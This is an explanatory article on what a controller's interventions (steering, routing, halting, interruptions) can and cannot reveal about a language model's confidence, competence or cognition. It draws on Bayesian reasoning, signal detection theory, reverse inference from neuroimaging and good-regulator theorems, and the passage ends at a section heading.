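# Inferring a model's internal states from the interventions applied to it

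## Controllers, interventions and the claims drawn from them

Many AI systems combine a model, which produces the output, with a controller, which steers the model, sends some of its work elsewhere or decides how long it computes. Researchers often treat records of the controller's actions as evidence about the model. In one invented example, a company runs two language models, A and B, on the same mathematics problems. A smaller program reads the text as it appears and can interrupt at the end of any paragraph with an instruction to check the last step. It interrupts at 10% of paragraph ends when A is writing and at 30% when B is. An engineer concludes from these figures that B is less confident.

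The figures measure the smaller program's behaviour, which an unsure model could produce, so the engineer may be right. Other possibilities are that B's style resembles text the program learned to interrupt in training, or that interruptions help B more.

The *model* is the system the claim is about. A *controller* is any rule or trained network that chooses what to do to a model, whether it is a separate program, as in the example, or part of the model itself. An *intervention* is one action by the controller. A *decision point* is a moment at which the controller could intervene, whether or not it does. The *intervention log* lists the decision points and the controller's choice at each, and the *intervention rate* (10% for A, 30% for B) is the share of decision points with an intervention. The *state* is the property of the model the claim is about, at a given moment or on a given input.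 In the example, the state is B's lack of confidence, which the log does not record.

The boundary between model and controller is partly a matter of convention. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds the prompts, calls outside tools and controls each call to the model. A statement about "the agent" can be true of the model and harness together but false of the model alone, so researchers who attribute a state to an agent have to specify whether it belongs to the model, the harness or the combination.

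### How a language model produces text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. As Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, explain, the network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*, each of which revises them in the light of the surrounding text. The lists partway through are the model's *hidden activations*. (Many papers call them hidden states, which is a different use of the word from the one above.) After the last layer the network computes a score x for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into *output probabilities*:

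p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

Here T is the *temperature*, a number that the user sets. A low temperature gives nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Developers first train a model on existing text, adjusting its parameters so that its probabilities fit the tokens that come next. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts, a scoring rule gives each result a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more probable. Developers can also train a controller this way, for instance with a reward for right answers and a bonus for short ones. Such a reward contains no term for the model's confidence.

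### Steering, routing and adaptive compute

Steering controllers change what a model does while it generates. Some insert text, like the program in the invented case, and others change the hidden activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) describes the basic form of the second kind, in which the controller replaces the activations h at a chosen layer and position with h + αv. Here v is a *steering vector*, a direction that researchers associate with some behaviour, and α sets the strength. The model's weights don't change. According to the short history in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), Turner and colleagues (2023) obtained their vectors by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for an opposing prompt, and Rimsky and colleagues (2024) averaged such differences over many examples to get a steadier direction. In much steering, the researcher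 adds the vector every time, so the intervention rate is 100% and carries no information about any particular moment. The log is more informative when the controller decides whether to intervene, as in the method that Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) present in *Steering When Necessary*, which uses the model's activations during generation to decide whether to steer and how strongly.

Routing controllers choose which model handles a query. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, distinguish routing, a single decision that maps a query to one model, from cascading, in which a small model answers first and the system moves to a larger one if the answer looks inadequate. A cascade can use the token probabilities of the first answer or the result from a separate checking program. A router that decides before generation has only the query,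 what it learned from past results, and perhaps some data on each model's price and speed, so its choice cannot respond to anything that happens inside the model as it answers that query. The decision rules range from a simple *threshold*, a level of some signal above which the controller intervenes, to classifiers and policies trained by reinforcement learning. Some models also contain internal routers, which send each token to one or more of several sub-networks called experts.

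Adaptive-compute controllers set how long a model runs. Some cut off written reasoning, while others act inside looped Transformers, a design that *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) surveys. An ordinary network passes its activations through each layer once, whereas a looped one applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so that h₁ = F(h₀), h₂ = F(h₁), and so on for R rounds. A final module then turns the result into a prediction. If the designers fix R in advance, there is no controller. In an adaptive version, a *halting head*, a small layer that gives the probability of stopping after each round, can set R for each input. The intervention here is the stop, and people tend to interpret an early stop as a sign of confidence. In the invented case, they interpret an intervention as a sign of a lack of confidence. Interventions therefore have no fixed psychological meaning,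 and a claim has to specify which action it is based on.

### Confidence, competence and cognition

"Less sure of itself" is a claim about confidence. Engineers easily go from there to claiming that B is worse at mathematics, or that it searches through alternatives where A recalls the method. These three claims need different tests.

*Confidence* is how strongly the model's processing favours one answer. Keeling and Street describe three ways of measuring it, using the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*. An experimenter can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. They can also ask the question 100 times and count the answers. If 95 are "David Fincher", that suggests a confidence of around 95%; if Fincher gets 40, Sofia Coppola 35 and Quentin Tarantino 25, it suggests around 40% confidence in Fincher. Finally, they can ask whether Fincher directed the film, true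 or false, and read off the probability of the token "True".

All of these measures have weaknesses. A stated percentage is sampled text and could have come out differently. The spread of repeated answers depends on the temperature and on any rule that discards unlikely tokens, both of which the user controls. Keeling and Street suggest using the training temperature, typically 1, and discarding no tokens. Output probabilities apply to tokens, which are bits of text, while confidence concerns whether something is true. Keeling and Street also consider it an open question whether language models have degrees of belief in the sense that people do. A practical claim can avoid that question and still be falsifiable if it specifies how confidence is measured. For example, "B is less confident than A" might mean that over 100 runs per problem, at temperature 1 with no tokens discarded, B's most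 frequent answer takes a smaller share than A's.

A firm tone does not establish that a model is certain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and grading reward a language model for guessing when it is uncertain, because a guess sometimes scores a point and admitting ignorance does not.

*Competence* is how likely the model is to succeed on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. Researchers test it by fixing the tasks, the prompt and the number of attempts, then counting successes. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and adds that failure does not prove the capability is missing. Inferring competence from performance can go wrong in both directions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model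 evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a well-prepared student who fails because of anxiety.

The conditions also matter for language models. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models each factual question six times and kept the questions that a model got right every time. When they changed the wording around these questions, between about 4% and 14% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model, the question set and the wording. One model named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under a plain prompt, but named the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

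A *claim about cognition* is a claim about what process produces the output, such as planning, searching or recalling. Counting successes is not enough to establish one, because, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, humans and AI systems can be about equally competent at a task and still use different heuristics. For example, *Representation in large language models* (2025) recounts a 2019 finding that the language model BERT relied in part on word overlap when judging whether one sentence follows from another. It treated a sentence as a consequence if all its words occurred in the premise. This gives the right answer on many ordinary examples but fails on a pair such as "the doctor paid the lawyer" and "the lawyer paid the doctor". Testing a claim about cognition therefore requires at least two candidate processes, and a set of inputs or a manipulation of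 the model's internals that would produce different results depending on which process the model uses.

A model's confidence doesn't always match its competence. Simhi and colleagues studied errors that models made on questions they could otherwise answer, and measured certainty in several ways, including the probability of the answer's first token. They set the cut-off between "certain" and "uncertain" at the point that best separated right answers from wrong ones, which makes confident errors harder to find. They still classed 9% to 43% of the errors as certain, and many correct answers as uncertain. The models date from 2024 and most have under ten billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. But one clear case is enough to show that confidence and competence can differ, so model B could be less confident than model A and still solve more problems.

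### The choice to intervene and the effect of intervening

People reading a log often confuse the question of why the controller intervened at a particular point with the question of what happened afterwards.

The controller's choice is evidence about whatever the controller responds to, which may not include the state in question. In *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a controller trained by reinforcement learning intervened less often on harder mathematics problems, the reverse of what the engineer in the invented case would expect. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) reports that commercial routers are commonly insensitive to how difficult a query is.

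Comparing a model's output with and without an intervention, other things being equal, gives ordinary causal evidence of the intervention's effect. Simhi and colleagues used steering to check their sorting of errors. A steering vector supplies no outside facts, so it should repair an error only where the model already has the right answer in its parameters. Steering towards truthful answers corrected about 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the models could otherwise answer, and 5% to 7% of the errors on questions they had never answered correctly. The researchers steered every test example rather than letting a controller pick cases. However, they built a separate vector for each group of errors, so the difference may partly reflect one vector being better than the other.

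The strength of the intervention can also be the experimental variable. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) varies it in small steps and traces how the model's interpretation of different words shifts. Because the experimenter sets every value, all the information about the model comes from its response and none from the settings.

The effects of interventions are harder to measure when a controller chooses when to intervene. If the program in the invented case interrupts mostly on hard problems, interrupted runs can contain more wrong answers than uninterrupted ones, even if every interruption helps. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients. Moslem and Kelleher describe a version in routing, where historical logs contain only the answer of the model that received each query. Tsiourvas and colleagues (2025)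 train routers on such logs and correct statistically for the bias in which queries went to which model. Where an experiment is possible, a *matched random control* is simpler. The experimenter intervenes at random, at the same rate or cost as the controller, and compares the results.

Answering one question does not answer the other. If interruptions raise B's accuracy, they help B, but B may have been fully confident in a wrong answer before each one. If they have no effect, the controller may still have interrupted exactly when B was unsure.

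### Reverse inference

Brain researchers have argued for two decades about inferring a hidden state from a sign of it. Fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, but the primer *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* points out that learning, surprise and attention activate it too. An active amygdala therefore isn't enough to conclude that a person is afraid.

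In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack called this step *reverse inference* and described an "epidemic" of it in his field. The usual inference from brain imaging has the form "if mental process X is engaged, then brain area Z is active". Reverse inference goes the other way: area Z was active during this task, and in other studies it was active when process X was supposedly engaged, so this task engages process X. One of his examples is a study of rats that found more activity in the striatum, an area linked to reward, while mothers suckled their pups than after a dose of cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine.

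The argument is not deductively valid, though it would be if area Z were active only when process X is engaged. Otherwise, its strength depends on the area's *selectivity*, meaning how much more often it is active with the process than without it, and on how plausible it was beforehand that the process was engaged. Poldrack tested this on a region in Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language, using a database of published imaging results. The region was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language and in 199 of 2,353 that did not. If the odds that language was involved started out even, activity there would raise them to about 2.3 to 1, which Poldrack considers weak evidence.

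Poldrack held that reverse inferences carry some information and that researchers should estimate how much. Some readers went further and concluded that reverse inference is always worthless, which *When fixing problems kills personal development*, itself a brain-imaging study, calls too pessimistic. In a companion article to Poldrack's, Henson (2006) described a complementary "forward inference", in which researchers use qualitatively different patterns of brain activity to decide between competing theories. The engineer could do the equivalent by writing down, before opening the log, what it should look like if B is unsure and what it should look like if B merely has an unusual style.

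Poldrack noted that the problem affects inference from any observable data, including behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the criticism to research on neural networks. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in the brain of a dead fish. The AI counterpart uses a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property from hidden activations. The probe detects the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, even in a network with random weights. One error the paper identifies is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. The engineer's conclusion has this mismatch because it is a claim about confidence based on a rate of interruptions.

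The engineer has to make one more inference than the brain researcher. The striatum is part of the animal being scanned, but a separate controller is a second system. The engineer therefore has to infer from the interruption what the controller detected, and then infer the state of model B from that. A halting head provides more direct evidence because it works on the model's own activations. However, its developers trained it to decide when to stop, and the best time to stop may be when the model is sure of its answer or when further rounds would no longer help.

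## What an intervention rate can show about a hidden state

To infer from an intervention whether model B is in a particular state, the engineer needs three numbers: how often B is in that state, how often the controller intervenes when B is in it, and how often the controller intervenes when B is not. An intervention log gives only the overall intervention rate, which depends on all three.

### How much one intervention shows

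Suppose the hidden state is uncertainty, and the engineer defines it in a way that can be checked. At a decision point, the engineer saves the text so far, switches off the controller and lets the model finish the problem 100 times from there. The model counts as uncertain at that point if its most common final answer comes up fewer than 70 times.

Bayes' rule, which Poldrack applied to brain scans, then gives the probability of the state after an intervention:

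P(state | intervene) = P(intervene | state) × P(state) / [P(intervene | state) × P(state) + P(intervene | not state) × P(not state)]

The bar means "given". The rule is easier to use with odds, which are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite:

odds after an intervention = odds before × P(intervene | state) / P(intervene | not state)

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. If it is 1, the controller intervenes equally often whether or not the model is in the state, so an intervention is no evidence either way. A controller that intervenes at random has this ratio. If the ratio is below 1, an intervention is evidence against the state. Wen and colleagues trained a controller that intervened less often on harder mathematics problems. If the model is also less certain on those problems, that controller's likelihood ratio for uncertainty could be below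 1.

Suppose the model is uncertain at 20% of decision points, and the controller intervenes at 60% of those and 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 decision points, the model is uncertain at 200, and the controller intervenes at 120 of them. It also intervenes at 240 of the other 800, for a total of 360 interventions, or a rate of 36%. Observing an intervention therefore raises the probability that the model is uncertain from 20% to 33% (120 of 360). The controller is twice as likely to intervene when the model is uncertain, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds move from 1:4 to 1:2, but two-thirds of interventions still happen when the model isn't uncertain. Observing no intervention lowers the probability to 12.5%, since the model is uncertain at 80 of those 640 points.

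Poldrack cites a convention in which a ratio between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong. Even strong evidence can leave a state improbable if its starting probability is low. A ratio of 10 would raise the probability that the model is uncertain from 20% to 71%, but it would raise a probability of 2% to only 17%. Poldrack also notes that the starting probability depends on the task, so an engineer can't use a figure from competition mathematics for simple arithmetic.

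When a run contains several interventions, the engineer can multiply their ratios only if the interventions are independent given the state. A program that learned to interrupt a certain writing style will interrupt repeatedly for the same reason, so the tenth interruption may add almost no evidence about the state beyond what the first provided.

Counting each kind of intervention separately can make the evidence stronger. Poldrack's ratio for language was 1.7 when he counted activity anywhere in a cube of brain 40 mm wide, and 4.5 when the cube was 4 mm wide. Wen and colleagues' controller can prompt the model to reason more concisely, skip intermediate steps or conclude. These actions may have quite different likelihood ratios for the same state, and combining them into a single intervention rate hides the difference.

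### Why the rate does not fix the state

Now suppose the model is uncertain at 60% of decision points, and the controller intervenes at 40% of those and 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 points, the controller intervenes at 240 where the model is uncertain and 120 where it isn't. The total is again 360, so the intervention rate is still 36% even though the model is uncertain three times as often.

Write u for the share of decision points at which the model is uncertain, h for the *hit rate*, P(intervene | state), and f for the *false alarm rate*, P(intervene | not state). The intervention rate r is then

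r = u × h + (1 − u) × f = f + u × (h − f)

This is one equation with three unknowns. A rate of 36% fits every value of u from 0% to 100%, since h and f could both be 36%. A longer log gives a more precise estimate of r but doesn't narrow the range of u. If the engineer knew that the false alarm rate was 30%, u would have to be at least 8.6%, because the hit rate can't exceed 100%, but u could still be as high as 100%.

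The same arithmetic applies to models A and B, which have intervention rates of 10% and 30%. A could be uncertain at 20% of decision points, with a hit rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 5%, while B is uncertain at only 10%, with a hit rate of 48% and a false alarm rate of 28%. These figures give exactly the two intervention rates, even though B is the more confident model.

A rate of zero has the same weakness. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that judged AI agents handling customers' transactions. The judge found about a fifth of the known kinds of fault, and in one batch it reported no faults. The paper concludes that a 0% rate from such a judge puts no bound on the true rate without independent human data. By the same reasoning, a controller that never intervenes may be monitoring a model that is never uncertain, or it may be unable to detect uncertainty.

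Counting how many interventions came at moments of real uncertainty may not be enough to infer the hidden state, as research on police searches shows. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes officers who estimate the probability that a driver is carrying contraband and search the car if it exceeds a threshold. In a hypothetical case, officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Both pairs of figures suggest a lower threshold for red drivers. They fit thresholds of 30% for red and 35% for blue, but they fit 30% for red and 25% for blue equally well if the probabilities for blue drivers are more spread out.

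Simoiu and colleagues got around this by assuming that a driver's race and the police department each contribute separately to the spread of probabilities, and fitted the resulting model to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. They needed the assumption because nobody knows what was in the cars that officers didn't search. Engineers, however, can often go back to a decision point where the controller did nothing and measure the model's state there.

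### Separating sensitivity from threshold

Psychologists met this problem when they tried to measure the faintest sound or light that a person can detect. According to a chapter from the National Academies, the classical methods did not separate how well a person's senses work from how willing the person is to say "yes". Separating the two requires measuring how often the person says "yes" when the stimulus is present and how often when it is absent.

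*Signal detection theory* describes the person, or here the controller, as receiving evidence that varies from case to case and tends to be higher when the state is present. The controller intervenes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity* is how far apart the evidence is, on average, with and without the state. (In medical testing, "sensitivity" means the hit rate, which also depends on the threshold.) If the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both cases, the standard formulas, of the kind that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, collected for psychologists, are

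sensitivity d′ = z(h) − z(f)

threshold c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The controller with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 30% has a sensitivity of 0.78. The controller with a hit rate of 40% and the same false alarm rate has a sensitivity of 0.27, although their intervention rates are equal.

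The next table keeps the sensitivity at 0.78 and the model's uncertainty at 20% of decision points, and changes only the threshold.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Intervention rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of uncertainty after an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 78% | 50% | 56% | 1.6 | 28% |
| Middle | 60% | 30% | 36% | 2.0 | 33% |
| High | 31% | 10% | 14% | 3.1 | 43% |

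The intervention rate quadruples from the bottom row to the top while the model stays the same. An engineer who saw the rate rise from 14% to 56% after a software update might conclude that the model had become less confident, when someone had only lowered the threshold. Each intervention is also stronger evidence when interventions are rare.

Estimating the hit rate and the false alarm rate takes labelled cases: decision points, some with an intervention and some without, at which the engineer has measured the state independently of the controller. With those two figures, the equation for the rate gives the share of uncertain points:

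u = (r − f) / (h − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists have used it since to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language models that grade other models' answers, and estimates the error rates from a separate labelled set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same equation.

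The correction is sensitive to small errors when h and f are close together, because it divides by their difference. In the 20% example the difference is 30 percentage points, so an error of one point in the intervention rate shifts the estimate of u by about three points. In the 60% example the difference is 10 points, and the same error shifts the estimate by ten points.

Comparing two models is even riskier. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), language models judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate on biology questions, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The shared rates fit poorly because the judge was much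 better at telling right answers from wrong ones when Qwen had written them. Using separate error rates for each model in the same formula removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

In the invented case, the engineer therefore needs labelled decision points from both A and B. Using labels from A alone would assume that the interrupting program works equally well on both models, and B's unfamiliar style is one reason to doubt that. Even when the error rates show no clear difference, a shared correction can still be wrong. On mathematics questions, Fiedler's data were compatible with equal judge quality for the two models, yet the shared correction put Gemma about 9 points behind when the two were practically level.

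Engineers also have to measure again after changing a setting, even one that looks like a pure threshold. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature works like a threshold in three small language models, using the probability that each model gave its own answer as the evidence that the answer was right. As temperature rose, sensitivity and threshold moved together in all the conditions and accuracy fell, whereas a pure threshold change would have left sensitivity the same. Cacioli attributes this to temperature changing the answers themselves as well as the confidence attached to them. Controllers that act during generation have a similar problem, because a lower threshold causes more interruptions, which change the text that follows and so the states at later decision points. Cacioli also found that the bell curves had unequal widths in every condition, so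 the simple formula for d′ is only approximate there.

### The limit set by the controller's inputs

Labelled cases can show how well a controller detects a state. Even without labels, a list of the controller's inputs gives an upper limit on how well it can detect that state.

Let S be the model's state at a decision point, X everything the controller receives there, and C its choice. If the controller has no access to the state except through X, the three form a chain, S → X → C. *Mutual information*, written M(S; X), measures how much learning X reduces an observer's uncertainty about S on average. The *data processing inequality* is the theorem that, in such a chain,

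M(S; X) ≥ M(S; C)

In other words, the controller's choice holds no more information about the state than its inputs do. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, presents it as one of several theorems that sound obvious in plain English, since processing an observation can only reduce its power to predict something else. *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives a short proof. The information that X and C together hold about S can be split in two ways:

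M(S; X, C) = M(S; X) + M(S; C | X) = M(S; C) + M(S; X | C)

Once X is known, C adds nothing about S, so M(S; C | X) is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so M(S; X) is at least as large as M(S; C). The two are equal only if X adds nothing about S once C is known.

A yes-or-no choice about whether to intervene usually loses a great deal of information about the model's hidden state. In the 20% example, knowing whether the controller intervened gives about 6% of the information needed to determine whether the model was uncertain. In the 60% example, it gives less than 1%.

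The theorem concerns the model's state when the controller makes its choice. An intervention may change that state afterwards, and the log then gives information about the later state because the controller helped cause it. For example, an instruction to check the last step could make the model less sure of an answer it had been confident in.

The inequality's clearest consequence is for a controller that receives only the prompt, such as a router that decides before generation. Given the prompt, its choice is independent of the model's momentary state, so the likelihood ratio among runs on that prompt is exactly 1. Wen and colleagues point out that the same problem may need a lot of computation early on and little once the model has found a promising solution, a change that such a controller cannot adjust to.

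The ratio can be higher across different prompts. Suppose half of the prompts are hard and half easy, and the model becomes uncertain in 40% of runs on a hard prompt and 10% on an easy one. Before each run, a controller reads the prompt and decides whether to allow a second attempt, which it does for 80% of hard prompts and 20% of easy ones. The model is uncertain in 25% of first attempts overall, but in 34% of those where the controller has allowed a second attempt. Among hard prompts alone, the figure is 40% whether or not the controller allowed one. The controller's logged decision is therefore evidence about whether the prompt tends to cause uncertainty, but adds no information about the particular run.

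Prompt-only controllers can predict average success in the same way. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's expected success rate on a question as the probability that a randomly sampled answer is correct, and estimates it from up to 50 answers per question. The paper compares ways of ranking about 4,000 competition mathematics problems by that rate before the model has written anything. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rank correlation with actual success (1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation) was 0.27 for question length, 0.47 for a simple statistical model of the wording and 0.64 for a probe of the model's hidden activations. For GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, the correlations were 0.19, 0.25 and 0.40, so prediction from the prompt worked less well where the model reasoned at length.

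The probe's better score is consistent with the limit. A fixed model computes its activations before generation from the prompt, so they contain no information about the coming run that the prompt lacks, but they hold the relevant information in a form that a simple classifier can use. The data processing inequality ignores how hard information is to extract, and this difficulty also matters for controllers that read the whole text. In an ordinary language model, the text so far determines the activations, so a controller with the same text has, in principle, all the information about the model's state. To use all of it, though, the controller might have to run the model itself. A controller therefore needs an input that contains information about the state, but having that input does not guarantee that it can detect the state.

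### Conditions for a sound inference

An inference from interventions to a state is sound when five conditions hold:

- The controller's inputs carry information about the state. For a momentary state, they have to include something produced during the run, such as the text so far or the activations.
- The controller's objective rewards responding to the state. Training usually rewards the gain from intervening, which may have little to do with the model's confidence.
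- The analyst has held other influences on the controller fixed, or has measured them. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) offers an example of measurement. Prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's first attempt at a program would be correct, so the researchers removed the linear effect of length from every activation value before training a second probe.
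- The policy is stable, meaning that the controller's parameters, threshold and settings stay the same throughout the log and between the labelling and the use of the labels.
- An independent measure confirms the link. If the controller reads token probabilities, checking its choices against the same token probabilities proves very little. The measure can have errors of its own: when people checked a sample of Cacioli's automatically scored answers, they found a missed-match rate of 30%, where a missed match is a correct answer that the program had marked wrong.

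Few claims need all five.

| Claim | Conditions it needs |
|---|---|
| The controller intervened more often on B than on A | None beyond an accurate log |
| The controller will go on intervening more often on B | A stable policy, and the same kind of work for both models |
| The model succeeds less often on prompts where the controller intervenes | Inputs that carry information about the prompt, and success counts with the controller switched off |
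| An intervention makes it more likely that the model is uncertain at that moment | Inputs from the run itself, and independent labels for points with and without interventions |
| The model is uncertain at a certain share of decision points | The same inputs and labels, a stable policy, and labelled points that are typical of the log |
| B is uncertain more often than A | The same again, with separate labels for each model and other influences fixed or measured |
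| The model has become more confident since last month | A stable policy, other influences fixed or measured, and new labels for each period |
| The model searches through alternatives instead of recalling a method | All five, with an independent measure that would give different results for searching and recalling |

The controller's objective matters most when researchers apply the result to new tasks or another model without new labels. It matters least when labels are plentiful, because researchers can then measure the link between state and intervention directly. If training rewarded the controller for responding to uncertainty, there is some reason to expect it to keep doing so in the new setting. If it learned the link by accident, for instance because uncertain passages in its training data also tended to be long, the link may disappear when the new passages are short.

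## What a trained controller responds to

The best argument for inferring a model's state from a controller's choices starts with the controller's success. If the program that interrupts models A and B raises their scores more than the same number of random interruptions would, it very likely has information about what the models are doing.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a version of this for physical systems. They compare a controller that acts blindly with one that observes the system first, and measure success by the drop in the system's *entropy*, which is the unpredictability of its condition in bits. The limit is

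drop with observation ≤ largest drop without observation + M(S; C)

where M(S; C) is the mutual information between the system's state S and the controller's choice C. Each bit that the controller gathers can remove at most one extra bit of unpredictability, so a controller that beats every blind strategy must have some information about the system. The harder question is what that information is about.

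### The good regulator theorem

The best-known answer comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a system that produces events S and a regulator that produces events R, which together determine an outcome Z. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S is the movements of the bird and gun, R is the activity in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible.

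The proof assumes that the frequencies of the events in S stay fixed and that a set of probabilities P(R | S) describes the regulator completely. For convenience it also assumes that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator responds to each event in S with one fixed event in R.

To see why, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes meets the event s with the response r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes with r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Moving probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which would lower its entropy. But no regulator can achieve lower outcome entropy than an optimal one, so all of its responses to s must lead to the same outcome. It can then drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. Repeating this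 for every event leaves a fixed mapping from events S to responses R, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a mapping a model of the system. They note that other regulators can be equally successful, though unnecessarily complex.

This is a weak sense of "model". The mapping may give every event the same response, so a program that interrupts after every paragraph could qualify. Low entropy also means only that outcomes are predictable. If Z records only hit or miss, a hunter who always misses has zero outcome entropy.

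John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so a regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model. His version gives the regulator an input that may reveal the state only partly, and has it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. If two inputs imply the same probabilities for the system's state, they pose the same decision problem, and the simplest optimal regulator responds to them in the same way. It therefore behaves as if it had computed those probabilities and discarded the input, though it need not actually compute them.

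Wentworth adds further conditions under which a regulator must hold the probabilities internally. The regulator receives information in two parts. Before the second part arrives, it stores a summary of the first, keeping as little information as optimal play allows. The second part determines which of many "games" it has to play. The games are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities for the system's state require different moves in at least one game. The regulator therefore stores the same summary for first parts that imply the same probabilities, since distinguishing them would waste space, and different summaries for those that imply different probabilities, since confusing them would cause a mistake in some game. The summary thus corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities, which makes it a model in the ordinary sense.

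The interrupting program does not meet these conditions because it plays only one game, deciding whether to insert a fixed instruction. It can treat two situations identically whenever they call for the same decision, even if the model is sure of its answer in one and confused in the other.

### Agents that must contain a world model

Later theorems require more of the agent and reach stronger conclusions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes one decision in an environment of causally connected variables. The decision affects the agent's score but not the environment. Someone changes the environment, for instance by forcing a variable to a new value, and tells the agent about the change. The agent then has to decide well without retraining.

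In almost all problems of this type where the best decision depends on the environment, one can reconstruct the causal network behind the score from the optimal decisions under every such change. The method mixes several changes in varying proportions and finds the proportions at which the best decision flips. These flip points determine the network's structure and probabilities. When the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a different treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

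Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goals instead of the environment. Their agent sees the current state of a finite environment, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. It receives goals with up to n steps and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices alone then determine each transition probability P with an error of at most

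√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an optimal agent and a transition that happens half the time, the error bound is 10 percentage points at n = 51 and 1 point at n = 5,001. The proof gives the agent either-or goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), which extends the result to agents that do well only on average, describes a goal in which the agent commits at the start to a transition happening either at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice reveals the transition's probability. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The method recovered the probabilities with low average error, even though the agents failed completely on some goals.

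Their second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate results. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices don't usefully narrow down the transition probabilities, because the same choices can be optimal whatever those probabilities are. Nayebi likewise finds that one-step goals do not require an accurate model, and points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

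A controller with one fixed objective and a few possible actions is much closer to this limit than to the general agents of the theorems. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) derives how much an optimal policy for a single reward reveals to an observer who begins with no knowledge of the environment. With n states and m actions, it reveals exactly n log₂ m bits. With 20 states and two actions, that is 20 bits, just enough to record the better action in each state. The environment has 760 independent transition probabilities.

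*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker result. Whenever an agent keeps a system within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment that it updates as new input arrives. The beliefs may be trivial, and another observer may attribute different ones to the same agent. An engineer can therefore describe the interrupting program as "believing" that B is unsure, but even if that description fits, it does not establish that the program detects B's confidence.

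### When a cheap correlate is enough

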